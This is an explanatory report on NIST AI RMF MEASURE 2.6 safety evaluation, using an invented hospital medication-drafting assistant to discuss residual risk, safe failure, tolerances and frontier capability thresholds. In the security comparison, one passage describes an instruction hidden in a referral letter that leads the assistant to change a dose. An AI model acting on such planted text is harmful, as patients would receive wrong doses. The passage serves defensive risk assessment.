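# Safety evaluation and failure mode analysis of AI systems under NIST AI RMF MEASURE 2.6

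## What the NIST framework asks for in MEASURE 2.6

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework is guidance for organisations that want to find, measure and reduce the harm their AI systems might do. MEASURE 2.6 is its entry on safety. An organisation that follows it evaluates its system regularly and shows that the system is safe, that the remaining risk stays within a limit the organisation has chosen, and that the system can fail without endangering people or property.

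### The framework and its four functions

NIST developed the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to its resource-centre page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*. It issued a request for information, published several public drafts and held a series of workshops before releasing the framework on 26 January 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* programme page. NIST announced the framework as voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

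The working part of the document is the Core, which NIST also publishes separately as the *AI RMF Core* (2023). It divides risk management into four functions. GOVERN covers policies, responsibilities and culture, including who answers for the system and what risk the leadership will accept. MAP covers working out what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. MEASURE covers testing and monitoring. MANAGE covers what the organisation does with the results, including deciding whether to release the system and being able to switch it off. NIST explains that GOVERN applies to all of an organisation's work on AI risk, while the organisation can apply the other three to a particular system at a particular stage of its life.

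The framework divides each function into categories and then into numbered subcategories, 72 in all. Each subcategory describes an outcome in a sentence or two, without specifying how to achieve it. For example, the full text of MAP 1.5 is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." MEASURE 2.6 is in the category on trustworthy characteristics, alongside subcategories on privacy, fairness, explanation and environmental impact.

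NIST says that the Core is not a checklist and that organisations need not follow it in order, though it expects most users to set up GOVERN, start with MAP and then continue to the other functions. Organisations can also choose which subcategories to apply. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF without having done anything under MEASURE 2.6, so anyone assessing that claim needs to know which subcategories the company applied.

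Two companion publications add some detail on method. The Playbook is an online collection of suggested actions for every subcategory and, like the framework, is voluntary. Profiles adapt the framework to a setting or technology. The most relevant here is the 2024 profile on generative AI, which covers systems that produce content such as text, images and code.

The following example, including its figures, is invented to help explain the wording. A hospital uses an AI system, called the discharge assistant, to draft medication instructions for patients going home. The system produces 100,000 drafts a year, and a pharmacist reviews each one.

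### Version 1.0 remains current

As of December 2026, the current version of the framework is still 1.0. Several blogs have wrongly reported that version 2.0 has been published. In August 2026, NIST stated at the top of its resource centre that it was updating version 1.0. NIST repeats this notice above the Playbook and adds that it will update the Playbook only after the framework, so the two could be inconsistent for a while.

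The revision's version number is unknown. Under the numbering rule in NIST's 2023 document, the first digit changes only with a major revision, and a minor one would be 1.1. NIST also expected to hold a formal review, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. A team gathering safety evidence now would benefit from recording which version it used, because the wording of MEASURE 2.6 may change.

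NIST is also planning a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it on 7 April 2026 (*AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

Under Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 (number from Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*), federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" in everything except statutory text. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so it covers the same systems. NIST now uses "SI" in new material such as its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), but the framework keeps its old name, even on the agency's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

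### The wording, clause by clause

MEASURE 2.6 is three sentences long, and nearly every phrase in it creates a separate piece of work.

**Regular evaluation.** The organisation must have the system "evaluated regularly for safety risks" that it identified under MAP. NIST says elsewhere in the Core that systems should be tested before deployment and regularly during operation, but it leaves the interval to the organisation. Annual testing alone would suit the discharge assistant badly, because a supplier could replace the underlying model the day after the hospital tested it.

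The reference to MAP matters more than the word "regularly", because the safety evaluation can be no better than the list of hazards identified under MAP. If nobody at the hospital recorded there that the assistant might leave out an instruction to stop an old medicine, nobody will test for it under MEASURE 2.6, however often the tests run. Two neighbouring entries partly address this problem. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation starts with its most significant risks and documents those it will not or cannot measure. Under MEASURE 3.1, it keeps looking for unanticipated risks once the system is in use.

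The system "to be deployed" must be "demonstrated to be safe". The organisation therefore has the burden of proof, and an absence of recorded failures does not meet it if nobody has looked for them. For the hospital, that system is the assistant as staff will use it, connected to the hospital's patient records and with its pharmacists reviewing the drafts. A supplier's test results for the language model alone are relevant evidence, but they do not cover the whole system.

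NIST doesn't say what "safe" adds to the next clause, which already limits the remaining risk. If the word means free of all risk, assessors would have to fail every system that writes medication instructions, and the clause about remaining risk would be pointless. The workable reading is that a system is safe when the organisation can show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. An assessor who ignores the word will pass a system whose owner has written down a tolerance but produced no evidence of meeting it.

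**Remaining risk within tolerance.** NIST requires that the system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place, and NIST defines it in MANAGE 1.4 as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Risk tolerance is the amount of risk the organisation has decided in advance to accept. In its generative AI profile, NIST describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences.

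If a team multiplies probability by severity, which is the usual way to combine them, it can write the clause as an inequality:

p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ ≤ T

Here pᵢ is the probability that harm i still occurs given how well the safeguards actually work, mᵢ is the size of that harm, and T is the tolerance. NIST does not give this formula, and there are good reasons to be wary of it. The harms need a common unit, and it is hard to find one for a day of nausea and a death. The total can also be within tolerance even when it includes a rare catastrophe that the organisation would never accept on its own. The word "unmitigated" is also awkward because, taken literally, it would exclude any risk that a safeguard has reduced but not removed, which includes most of the risks worth worrying about.

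The pharmacist is such a safeguard. The hospital's residual risk comes from the errors that get past both the assistant and the pharmacist, so the hospital can't establish it by testing the assistant alone or by assuming that pharmacists catch everything. Even if only one draft in 10,000 reached a patient with a harmful error, that would affect ten patients a year at a hospital that produces 100,000 drafts annually.

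**Safe failure.** The organisation must also show that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". A system is beyond its knowledge limits when it lacks the information or training to answer reliably. The organisation has already documented these limits under MAP 2.2, along with how people will use and oversee the output.

The phrase "made to operate" implies that the system may not control which cases it receives. A busy ward will use the discharge assistant for a patient whether or not the patient resembles anyone in the test data. The word "particularly" means that the system must also fail safely within its knowledge limits, for instance when the connection to the laboratory results drops halfway through an ordinary draft.

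Suppose a patient is taking a trial drug that appears in none of the assistant's reference material. The assistant fails safely if it produces no instructions for that drug, hands the case to the pharmacist and explains why. If it instead produces a fluent, plausible dose, the failure is dangerous, and harder for the pharmacist to catch than a blank draft. Generative systems are prone to this second kind of failure. In the profile, NIST calls it confabulation, meaning false content stated confidently, and gives the example of a confabulated summary of patient information that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

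**Three kinds of metric.** The last sentence of MEASURE 2.6 concerns numbers. Safety metrics should reflect the system's reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times when the system fails. (The Playbook copy has "implicate" where the Core has "reflect". Nothing seems to hang on it.)

Before release, the hospital can estimate reliability and robustness by measuring how often a draft contains a serious dosing error and how much that rate rises when the patient's record is incomplete or badly formatted. Monitoring metrics describe how well the hospital can observe the live system, such as the share of drafts it checks a second time and the delay before it would notice a rise in errors. Response time is how long the assistant keeps producing drafts after someone, such as a pharmacist, spots a dangerous pattern. A team with excellent test scores may never have measured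 response time, and by NIST's wording its set of safety metrics would then be incomplete. NIST sets no threshold for any of these three kinds of metric.

### How safety differs from validity and security

The entries on either side of 2.6 overlap with it, and teams often file evidence under the wrong one.

MEASURE 2.5 concerns validity and reliability. An organisation shows that the system does its job and documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on this function, recommends tools from measurement science, including checks that a test measures the intended concept, statistical estimates of variation such as confidence intervals, and a log of every attempt to use the system outside its valid range.

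Safety depends on consequences, so a system's accuracy doesn't establish its safety. If the discharge assistant got 99.9% of its drafts right, but the few errors all concerned blood thinners, where a wrong dose can kill, it would be accurate by most measures and may well be unsafe. It could pass 2.5 and fail 2.6. A version that declined every case and referred it to the pharmacist would harm nobody but be worthless, so it would pass 2.6 and fail 2.5.

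The two entries depend on each other, and a team's safe-failure tests under 2.6 should start from the limits it documents under 2.5. NIST doesn't fully separate the two. Its generative AI profile lists the regular review of safety guardrails under 2.5, together with a review of why the organisation judged the system safe to deploy. Anyone assembling evidence for 2.6 would want to include that action too.

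MEASURE 2.7 covers security and resilience. The typical threat is an attacker who feeds the system misleading inputs, corrupts its training data or steals the model. Under 2.7, NIST's Playbook includes red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and measures such as time-to-bypass, the time an attacker needs to get past a defence. Resilience is the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. NIST adds that a resilient system can degrade "safely and gracefully", which is very close to the safe failure in 2.6.

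Where 2.6 and 2.7 overlap, it is sensible to record the cause and the consequence separately. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a referral letter, and the assistant reads the letter as part of the patient's file and changes a dose in its draft. The 2.7 record covers how the instruction got in and how hard that would be to repeat. Whether the patient gets the wrong dose, and whether anything stops the draft first, belongs in the 2.6 record. One test can provide evidence for both records.

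### What the Playbook suggests

Most of the practical content of 2.6 is in the Playbook. NIST names transportation, manufacturing and security as settings where failures can physically harm people or the environment. Systems that could endanger life, health, property or the environment should be tested thoroughly before deployment and evaluated regularly afterwards, both in normal operation and beyond their proposed use.

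The first suggested actions are to work with test data and simulation before testing in production, and to track several measures of quality and error at once. The hospital might run the assistant on old discharge records and compare its drafts with the instructions pharmacists gave before using it to draft instructions for current patients. Tracking several measures helps the team notice poor results in a subset of cases that a good average would hide.

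NIST next describes two kinds of stress test. In the first, the team reproduces problems it should expect anyway, such as high load or concept drift, a gradual change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. New prescribing guidelines would cause drift in the discharge assistant by making last year's correct answer wrong. In the second, the team deliberately pushes the system past its known limitations. NIST wants domain experts involved. A software engineer can double the number of requests, but it takes a pharmacist to think of the patient with failing kidneys whose usual dose has become toxic.

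NIST also suggests testing under conditions similar to those of past incidents and near-misses. A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The references under 2.6 include two public collections of AI failures, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. A hospital would probably learn more from its own reports of medication errors, including those from before it used AI, since an AI system can also confuse similar drug names.

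Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running system to find out how the rest behaves. NIST's references include Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that shuts down servers at random so that engineers have to build services that keep working when servers fail. To apply the method to the discharge assistant, a tester would cut off the laboratory results, deliver the medication list late or attach two patients' records to one request. If the assistant still produces drafts that look complete without the laboratory results, the tester has found a dangerous failure that an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown.

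After these tests, the Playbook asks the team to document the range of conditions under which it has tested the system and shown that it fails safely. This is perhaps the most useful item in the Playbook's treatment of 2.6, because it replaces the general claim that "the assistant fails safely" with a list of tested and untested conditions. For example, the team might record that the assistant fails safely when laboratory results are missing or a drug is unknown, but that it has not been tested on records in a foreign language. NIST also asks the team to keep improving the system as it gains experience, so that it fails safely under more conditions.

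The remaining suggestions concern the live system. The team monitors performance in real time so that it can respond quickly to incidents. It also collects safety statistics, such as NIST's examples of performance outside the expected range, incident response times, downtime and injuries, partly because affected communities or oversight bodies may ask for them and they are hard to reconstruct later. It writes an incident response plan, practises it and measures how long the response takes. This practice provides evidence about response times, which are one of the three kinds of metric in 2.6. Finally, the team keeps comparing its testing and monitoring results with its risk tolerance after release.

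NIST notes in passing that reports on safety incidents often trace them to organisational dynamics and culture, and suggests that independent auditors can offer a useful view of the evidence. One of its documentation questions is whether suppliers, users and others outside the organisation have a way to report risks. In the hospital's case, the two people best placed to notice a strange instruction are both outside the organisation, since they are the patient at home and the local pharmacist.

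NIST's advice is sound but lacks detail in places. It mentions "exhaustive testing", which is impossible for a system that reads free text, since nobody can test every possible patient record. Under 2.6, it doesn't say how many tests are enough or name a method for finding the failures to test, although engineers in other industries have used such methods for decades. A team could follow every suggestion in good faith and still have no argument that its list of hazards was reasonably complete.

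### Seven more actions for generative AI

In July 2024, NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) in response to President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The profile, which shares its main title with the original framework, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also suggests actions for many of the original framework's subcategories, including seven for MEASURE 2.6.

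| Action | What NIST suggests | Relevance to the discharge assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.6-001 | Assess harm to people who meet explicit, offensive or violent material while training or maintaining the system | Slight, because the material is clinical |
| MS-2.6-002 | Check training data for bias, privacy and copyright violations, obscenity, extremism, violence and weapons information | Some, mainly for privacy and bias |
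| MS-2.6-003 | Re-evaluate the safety features of a fine-tuned model when risk exceeds the tolerance | High if the hospital trains the model further on its own records |
| MS-2.6-004 | Review outputs for validity and safety, and generated code for risks to decisions that rely on it | High, because patients act on the drafts |
| MS-2.6-005 | Verify that the architecture can monitor outputs and can handle, recover from and repair errors after signs of trouble | High |
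| MS-2.6-006 | Verify proper handling of queries that could serve manipulation, extortion, impersonation, cyber-attacks or weapons creation | Slight, because only hospital staff use it |
| MS-2.6-007 | Regularly evaluate ways in which someone could get around the safety measures | Some, because outside documents enter the record |

The seven actions deal mostly with content and misuse: what is in the training data, what the system might help a malicious user do, and how someone could defeat its protections. The Playbook instead treats safety as a matter of stress, load, redundancy and response, as one would for a machine that could break down in a factory or on a road. Only MS-2.6-005 resembles the Playbook's concern with detecting an error and recovering from it. None of the seven covers simulation, near-misses, rehearsed response or what the system should do at the limits of its knowledge.

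This is partly because of how NIST wrote the profile. NIST states that the suggested actions mainly address the four topics its public working group concentrated on: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST also restricted the July 2024 profile to risks for which there was empirical evidence at the time, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. AI systems have changed a great deal since then.

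NIST labels each of the seven MEASURE 2.6 actions with the risks it addresses, and two risks that matter to a hospital appear only once each. Confabulation, the most important risk for medication instructions, appears only under MS-2.6-005. Human-AI configuration, which includes excessive reliance on a system's output, appears only under the action about workers who encounter disturbing material. So none of the seven is aimed at a pharmacist who stops reading drafts closely after approving four hundred good ones in a row.

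MS-2.6-003 also has an odd trigger. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised data, can weaken protections that the original developer built in. Under this action, a team re-evaluates those protections when the risk exceeds its tolerance, but it can hardly know that the risk has gone up without re-evaluating them. Action MS-2.7-008, in the security entry, is better because it has the team verify unconditionally that fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls, so the hospital should follow that action every time.

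The profile is still useful as a supplement to the Playbook. Developers of a public chatbot that answers questions from anyone have good reason to take MS-2.6-006 and MS-2.6-007 seriously, and the Playbook's actions under 2.6 would hardly prompt them to do so. But a safety evaluation of the discharge assistant based on the profile alone would cover extortion and weapons at length and include little about wrong doses.

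### What MEASURE 2.6 takes from MAP and passes to MANAGE

An organisation needs two inputs from MAP to carry out MEASURE 2.6, and the results are of little use until somebody acts on them under MANAGE.

One input is MAP 5.1, under which the organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified. NIST says these estimates may draw on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, and feedback from people outside the development team. They give the first values for the p's and m's in the inequality above, but the organisation makes them before testing the finished system, and they will often be poor. Testing under 2.6 should correct them, which is one reason NIST wants the whole process to be iterative. If simulation shows that the discharge assistant confuses two similar drug names five times as often as the hospital had supposed, the hospital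 has to update its entry under MAP 5.1 and perhaps its list of tests.

The main result goes to MANAGE 1.1, where the organisation makes a broader judgement than 2.6 requires: whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this function, describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice, and notes that AI may not be the right solution to the problem. The discharge assistant could satisfy every clause of 2.6 and still be a bad idea if the pharmacists spend longer correcting drafts than they used to spend writing instructions.

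Under MANAGE 1.4, the organisation documents the residual risks to end users and to those who acquire the system from it. This record is easy to neglect when the result is favourable, but some risk remains, and another organisation may not tolerate it. If the hospital licensed its assistant to a smaller clinic with no pharmacist on duty at weekends, the clinic would need to know which errors the hospital relied on its pharmacists to catch.

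MANAGE 2.4 requires the organisation to have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and people who know they are responsible for doing so. The response times in MEASURE 2.6 show how well this arrangement works. If the only person with authority to suspend the assistant is on holiday, the hospital cannot suspend it until that person returns.

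The other input from MAP is the organisation's risk tolerance, under MAP 1.5. Without it, nobody can check whether the residual risk is acceptable or make the continuing comparison that NIST recommends in the Playbook. NIST supplies no figure or default for hospitals or anyone else. The organisation has to decide how much risk it will accept before the test results come in, because a limit chosen afterwards can be made to fit any result.

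## Deciding what counts as a failure and how much risk is acceptable

A tolerance such as "one serious error in 10,000" means little until the organisation specifies which errors are serious and which patients, users and conditions the figure covers. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold that a claim that an AI system is reliable is valid only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The operating envelope is the range of users, inputs, tools and conditions in which the system should work. The organisation should write down the definition and the envelope, along with the tolerance, before the first test, because a team could otherwise adjust the definition or the envelope to make a bad result look good.

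### The operating envelope

Pan and colleagues say the envelope should cover the intended users, expected inputs, assumptions about the system's tools, likely changes in its surroundings and any hostile conditions it must withstand.

The envelope for the discharge assistant, an example with invented details and figures, might cover adults who are leaving general medical and surgical wards and whose records are in English. The envelope excludes children, chemotherapy and trial drugs. Ward staff request the drafts, and a hospital pharmacist reviews each one. The assistant has a working connection to the medication list and laboratory results, and it runs on one named version of the model. The hospital expects prescribing guidelines to change and outside letters to occasionally contain misleading text.

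An exclusion does little unless it is enforced. If ward staff can still request a draft for a child, sooner or later someone will, and the hospital could then report an excellent error rate for adults while harming children. The safest rule is to count every draft the assistant produces towards the tolerance, whether or not the patient was inside the envelope.

The envelope also limits how long the evidence lasts. According to Pan and colleagues, evidence holds only while the conditions remain "materially unchanged", and a team should retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes. People may disagree about what "materially" means, so the hospital should list in advance the changes that count. The list should include new model versions and also increases in the number of drafts each pharmacist reviews per hour, which are easier to miss because the software hasn't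 changed.

### What counts as a failure

Failures include wrong outcomes and some ways of reaching right ones. Pan and colleagues count policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures. Suppose the discharge assistant opens the wrong patient's laboratory results and happens to draft the correct dose. A test that checks only the dose would pass it, even though the same error may lead to a wrong dose for the next patient.

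Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. This standard is harder to apply because, as they point out, a model's written reasoning can be a plausible story composed after the fact. The hospital would do better to define process failures by what appears in its logs, such as which records the assistant opened and whether the laboratory results had arrived when it wrote the dose.

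Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and hands the case to a person. This is right for safety, but the hospital should still record how often it happens, because an assistant that left the hardest third of patients to the pharmacists would have a misleadingly low error rate.

Failures also differ in severity. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a safety failure multiplied by the average severity of the failures that occur. They add that severity is often heavy-tailed in AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text), so most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Sorting failures into severity classes keeps a fatal one visible, whereas an average over a thousand failures can look mild even if one of them killed somebody.

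There is no agreed set of classes for AI failures, and Pan and colleagues say the field still needs one. Meanwhile, a hospital can use scales for grading medication errors, which are older than these systems. Three classes are enough for the example.

| Class (invented) | What could happen if nobody stopped it | Wrong outcome | Unacceptable process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Inconvenience or brief discomfort | A mild laxative twice a day instead of once | A draft that doesn't record where a dose came from |
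| Moderate | An extra appointment or blood test | An antibiotic course two days too short | A routine dose based on yesterday's medication list |
| Serious | Emergency treatment, lasting injury or death | A weekly dose of methotrexate, an immune-suppressing drug, written as daily | A blood-thinner dose based on another patient's results |

The classes depend on the harm an error could have caused, because tests on old records harm nobody and an unsafe instruction is still unsafe if the patient happens to avoid harm. Two pharmacists can grade each error independently, without knowing which version of the assistant produced it, and a third can settle disagreements.

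A serious dosing error is a wrong drug, dose, frequency or duration, or a missing instruction to stop a medicine, that falls into the serious class. The error reaches a patient when it is on the approved sheet the patient takes home, even if a local pharmacist notices it the next day.

### The hospital's tolerance

The hospital decides that at most 1 serious dosing error may reach a patient per 10,000 drafts, or 10 a year.

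The assistant's own allowance is larger, because pharmacists catch some of its errors. If d is the rate of serious errors in the drafts, c is the share that pharmacists catch and t is the tolerance, the hospital needs:

d × (1 − c) ≤ t, so d ≤ t / (1 − c)

With t at 1 in 10,000 and c at 90%, d can be at most 1 in 1,000. The assistant can therefore produce at most 100 seriously flawed drafts a year, of which pharmacists would stop 90 and miss 10. If pharmacists caught only 80%, 20 errors would reach patients, and the assistant would have to halve its rate of seriously flawed drafts to compensate. The 90% is an assumption that the hospital has to check separately.

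The two forms of the tolerance agree only at the present volume. If the hospital expanded to 200,000 drafts a year, the rate would allow 20 errors but the annual limit would still allow only 10, so the hospital should decide now which one governs. It also has to keep counting drafts, because it can't calculate an error rate without them. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests in California. Ranking the companies by total events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

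This tolerance covers only one kind of failure, so the hospital also needs tolerances for privacy breaches and for the less severe classes. It would be wise to investigate any error that could have killed someone, even in a year with only three such errors.

### An absolute rate

The hospital's figure is an absolute rate, the usual kind of limit in older safety-critical industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

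An absolute rate doesn't loosen when a competitor releases something worse, and an outsider can compare it with the results. But the team still has to choose the rate, and borrowing one from another industry is a mistake. The hospital's 1 in 10,000 counts serious errors per draft, so it isn't comparable to the similar-looking upper nuclear limit, which counts deaths per plant-year. An absolute rate also gives a team no reason to improve after meeting it, and for very rare events the team may be unable to tell whether it has met the rate.

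Some events are so bad that no rate is acceptable. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. The hospital can do the same on a small scale by requiring, whatever the error rate, that ordinary software block any draft in which the name on the laboratory results differs from the name on the record.

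### Comparison with people or an existing system

A hospital might instead require that the assistant do no worse than pharmacists writing the instructions themselves. European transport regulation has a rule of this type called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". Ziosi and colleagues explain that under this rule, a new system may add no risk beyond that of the existing state of the art.

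This approach is appealing because it compares real alternatives. Patients went home with wrong instructions before the assistant existed, and rejecting a system that halves those errors because it still makes some would leave patients less safe.

The comparison depends on an accurate baseline. Suppose the old process let through 3 serious errors per 10,000 patients. Parity would then allow 30 a year, and the hospital's limit of 10 would be a large improvement. If the old rate was 0.5 per 10,000, the same limit would allow twice as many errors as before. The hospital can't know which is true unless it measures the old process before replacing it. Incident reports aren't enough, because staff report only the errors they notice. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of the AI RMF that discusses tolerance, warns that human baselines are hard to set because AI systems do different tasks from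 people and do them differently.

The baseline for judging risk also changes. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each comparison looks acceptable while total risk rises. If a hospital accepted every new version that was up to 10% riskier than the last, risk could reach about 2.6 times the original after ten versions, even though each version passed its comparison.

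### As low as reasonably practicable

Under the ALARP principle, an organisation reduces risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this generally means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Unlike a fixed rate, ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) gives the hospital a reason to keep reducing risk after it meets its target. Suppose the hospital has exactly 10 serious errors a year, which is within its tolerance, and a second check on blood thinners would prevent 4 of them for $60,000. That is $15,000 per serious error prevented, which is hardly disproportionate, so the hospital should add the check.

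ALARP's weakness is that the organisation usually estimates both the cost and the benefit. A hospital that doesn't want the second check can overstate the staff time and understate the harm, and there is no fixed limit to check its estimates against. ALARP alone also doesn't rule out a system whose risk is terrible but expensive to reduce, so it works best combined with an absolute limit. For the discharge assistant, the most defensible arrangement is probably a ceiling of 10 errors a year, ALARP below it, and a measured comparison with the old process to check that the ceiling doesn't allow worse results than before.

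### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models mostly set capability thresholds instead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines these as levels at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. METR counted twelve developers with such policies in December 2025, and several have since revised theirs.

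Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version on Anthropic's policy page (2026) on 2 December. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels: at "High", OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment, and at "Critical", it also requires them during development. An April 2026 update to Google DeepMind's framework (2025) added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the change, these levels lead to assessment and mitigation before a model reaches the company's critical level.

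The argument for this method is that there is no failure rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. A developer can test whether a model can help design a pathogen, and can act before anyone tries to use it that way. The threshold can even take effect before a model has the capability. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

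However, capability scores don't measure risk by themselves. Touzet and colleagues describe them as inputs to a risk model, which also needs to account for who would misuse the system, against what target and by what route. Most thresholds also specify the severity of a harm without the maximum acceptable probability, and a risk tolerance needs both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Neither framework attaches a maximum probability to these figures. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of the evidence, though it errs on the side of caution when it can't rule the threshold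 out.

Outside reviewers have criticised this vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance and called its criteria "vague and discretionary". It recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Meta was the only company with thresholds based on outcomes.

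A precise threshold can still be too lenient or measure the wrong risk. In its 2025 framework, xAI allowed a model to be deployed only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. This rule was easy to check, but a model could be dishonest 49% of the time and still pass. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing harmful aims of its own. xAI (2026) issued a newer framework in June.

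Anthropic's policy also judges risk partly by comparison with other developers. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, none is held to its limit. As checks, Anthropic undertakes to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any risk report in which the comparison plays a major role.

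These thresholds concern catastrophes, so none of them would help the hospital much. A supplier's model could be far below all of them and still write "daily" instead of "weekly".

### Why NIST sets no figure

Leaving the figure open lets an organisation choose a tolerance it already meets. If the hospital found that 40 serious errors a year were reaching patients, it could set a limit of 50 and satisfy the wording of MEASURE 2.6, while a more careful hospital that set a limit of 10 and had 12 errors would fail.

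NIST says in *Framing Risk* that acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use. A limit of one serious error in 10,000 is strict for a system that recommends films but would be disastrous for one that lands aircraft. NIST also expects organisations to follow existing laws and sector rules, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves only where no guidelines exist. OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm illustrate how law can change the figure.

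This is a good reason not to publish a universal number, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. NIST could let organisations choose the number and still ask them to justify it, date it and say who agreed to it. MAP 1.5 requires only that they determine and document it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which adapts the framework to such models, goes a little further, advising that limits on unacceptable risk reflect broadly recognised standards as well as the organisation's own tolerance. An assessor should hold the hospital to the same standard by asking why 10 errors is reasonable, and should not accept the hospital's ability to meet that limit as a justification.

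### Who decides and who bears the risk

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". This definition is awkward for the discharge assistant because the hospital saves time but the patient bears the risk of a wrong dose. NIST acknowledges elsewhere in *Framing Risk* that residual risk falls directly on users and on the people and communities affected.

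The team that builds or buys the system should therefore not set the limit, since it wants the project to go ahead. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, places technology risk under the oversight of senior leadership. In the hospital, the board or its patient-safety committee would set the limit, with advice from pharmacists on what is achievable and from patients on what they would accept. Patients may well care about things the staff hadn't considered, such as whether anyone will tell them a machine wrote the first draft.

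Frontier AI companies generally decide how much risk is acceptable, although the public bears that risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Touzet and colleagues outline an alternative in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits that society has set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that include the public.

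### How to spot a tolerance written after the results

Suppose the hospital's first tests find 1.4 serious errors per 1,000 drafts. With a 90% catch rate, 14 errors a year would reach patients, which is over the limit. The crude way to get under the limit is to raise it to 15. A subtler way is to raise the assumed catch rate to 93%, which lowers the total to 9.8. The team could also reclassify a few serious errors as moderate, or exclude patients with kidney disease from the envelope. The exclusion would be legitimate only if the assistant then refused to draft for those patients.

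An assessor should therefore compare the dates of all these choices with the date of the first test, preferably using a system that keeps old versions. Suspicious signs include a limit just above the measured rate, an explanation that refers to what the system can do but not to harm to patients, and an exclusion that matches the cases the system got wrong.

Revisions are sometimes justified, because laws change and people learn from incidents. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers changes to two thresholds since the previous report. These changes are frequent for a limit, but the company publishes a marked-up comparison with each version, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

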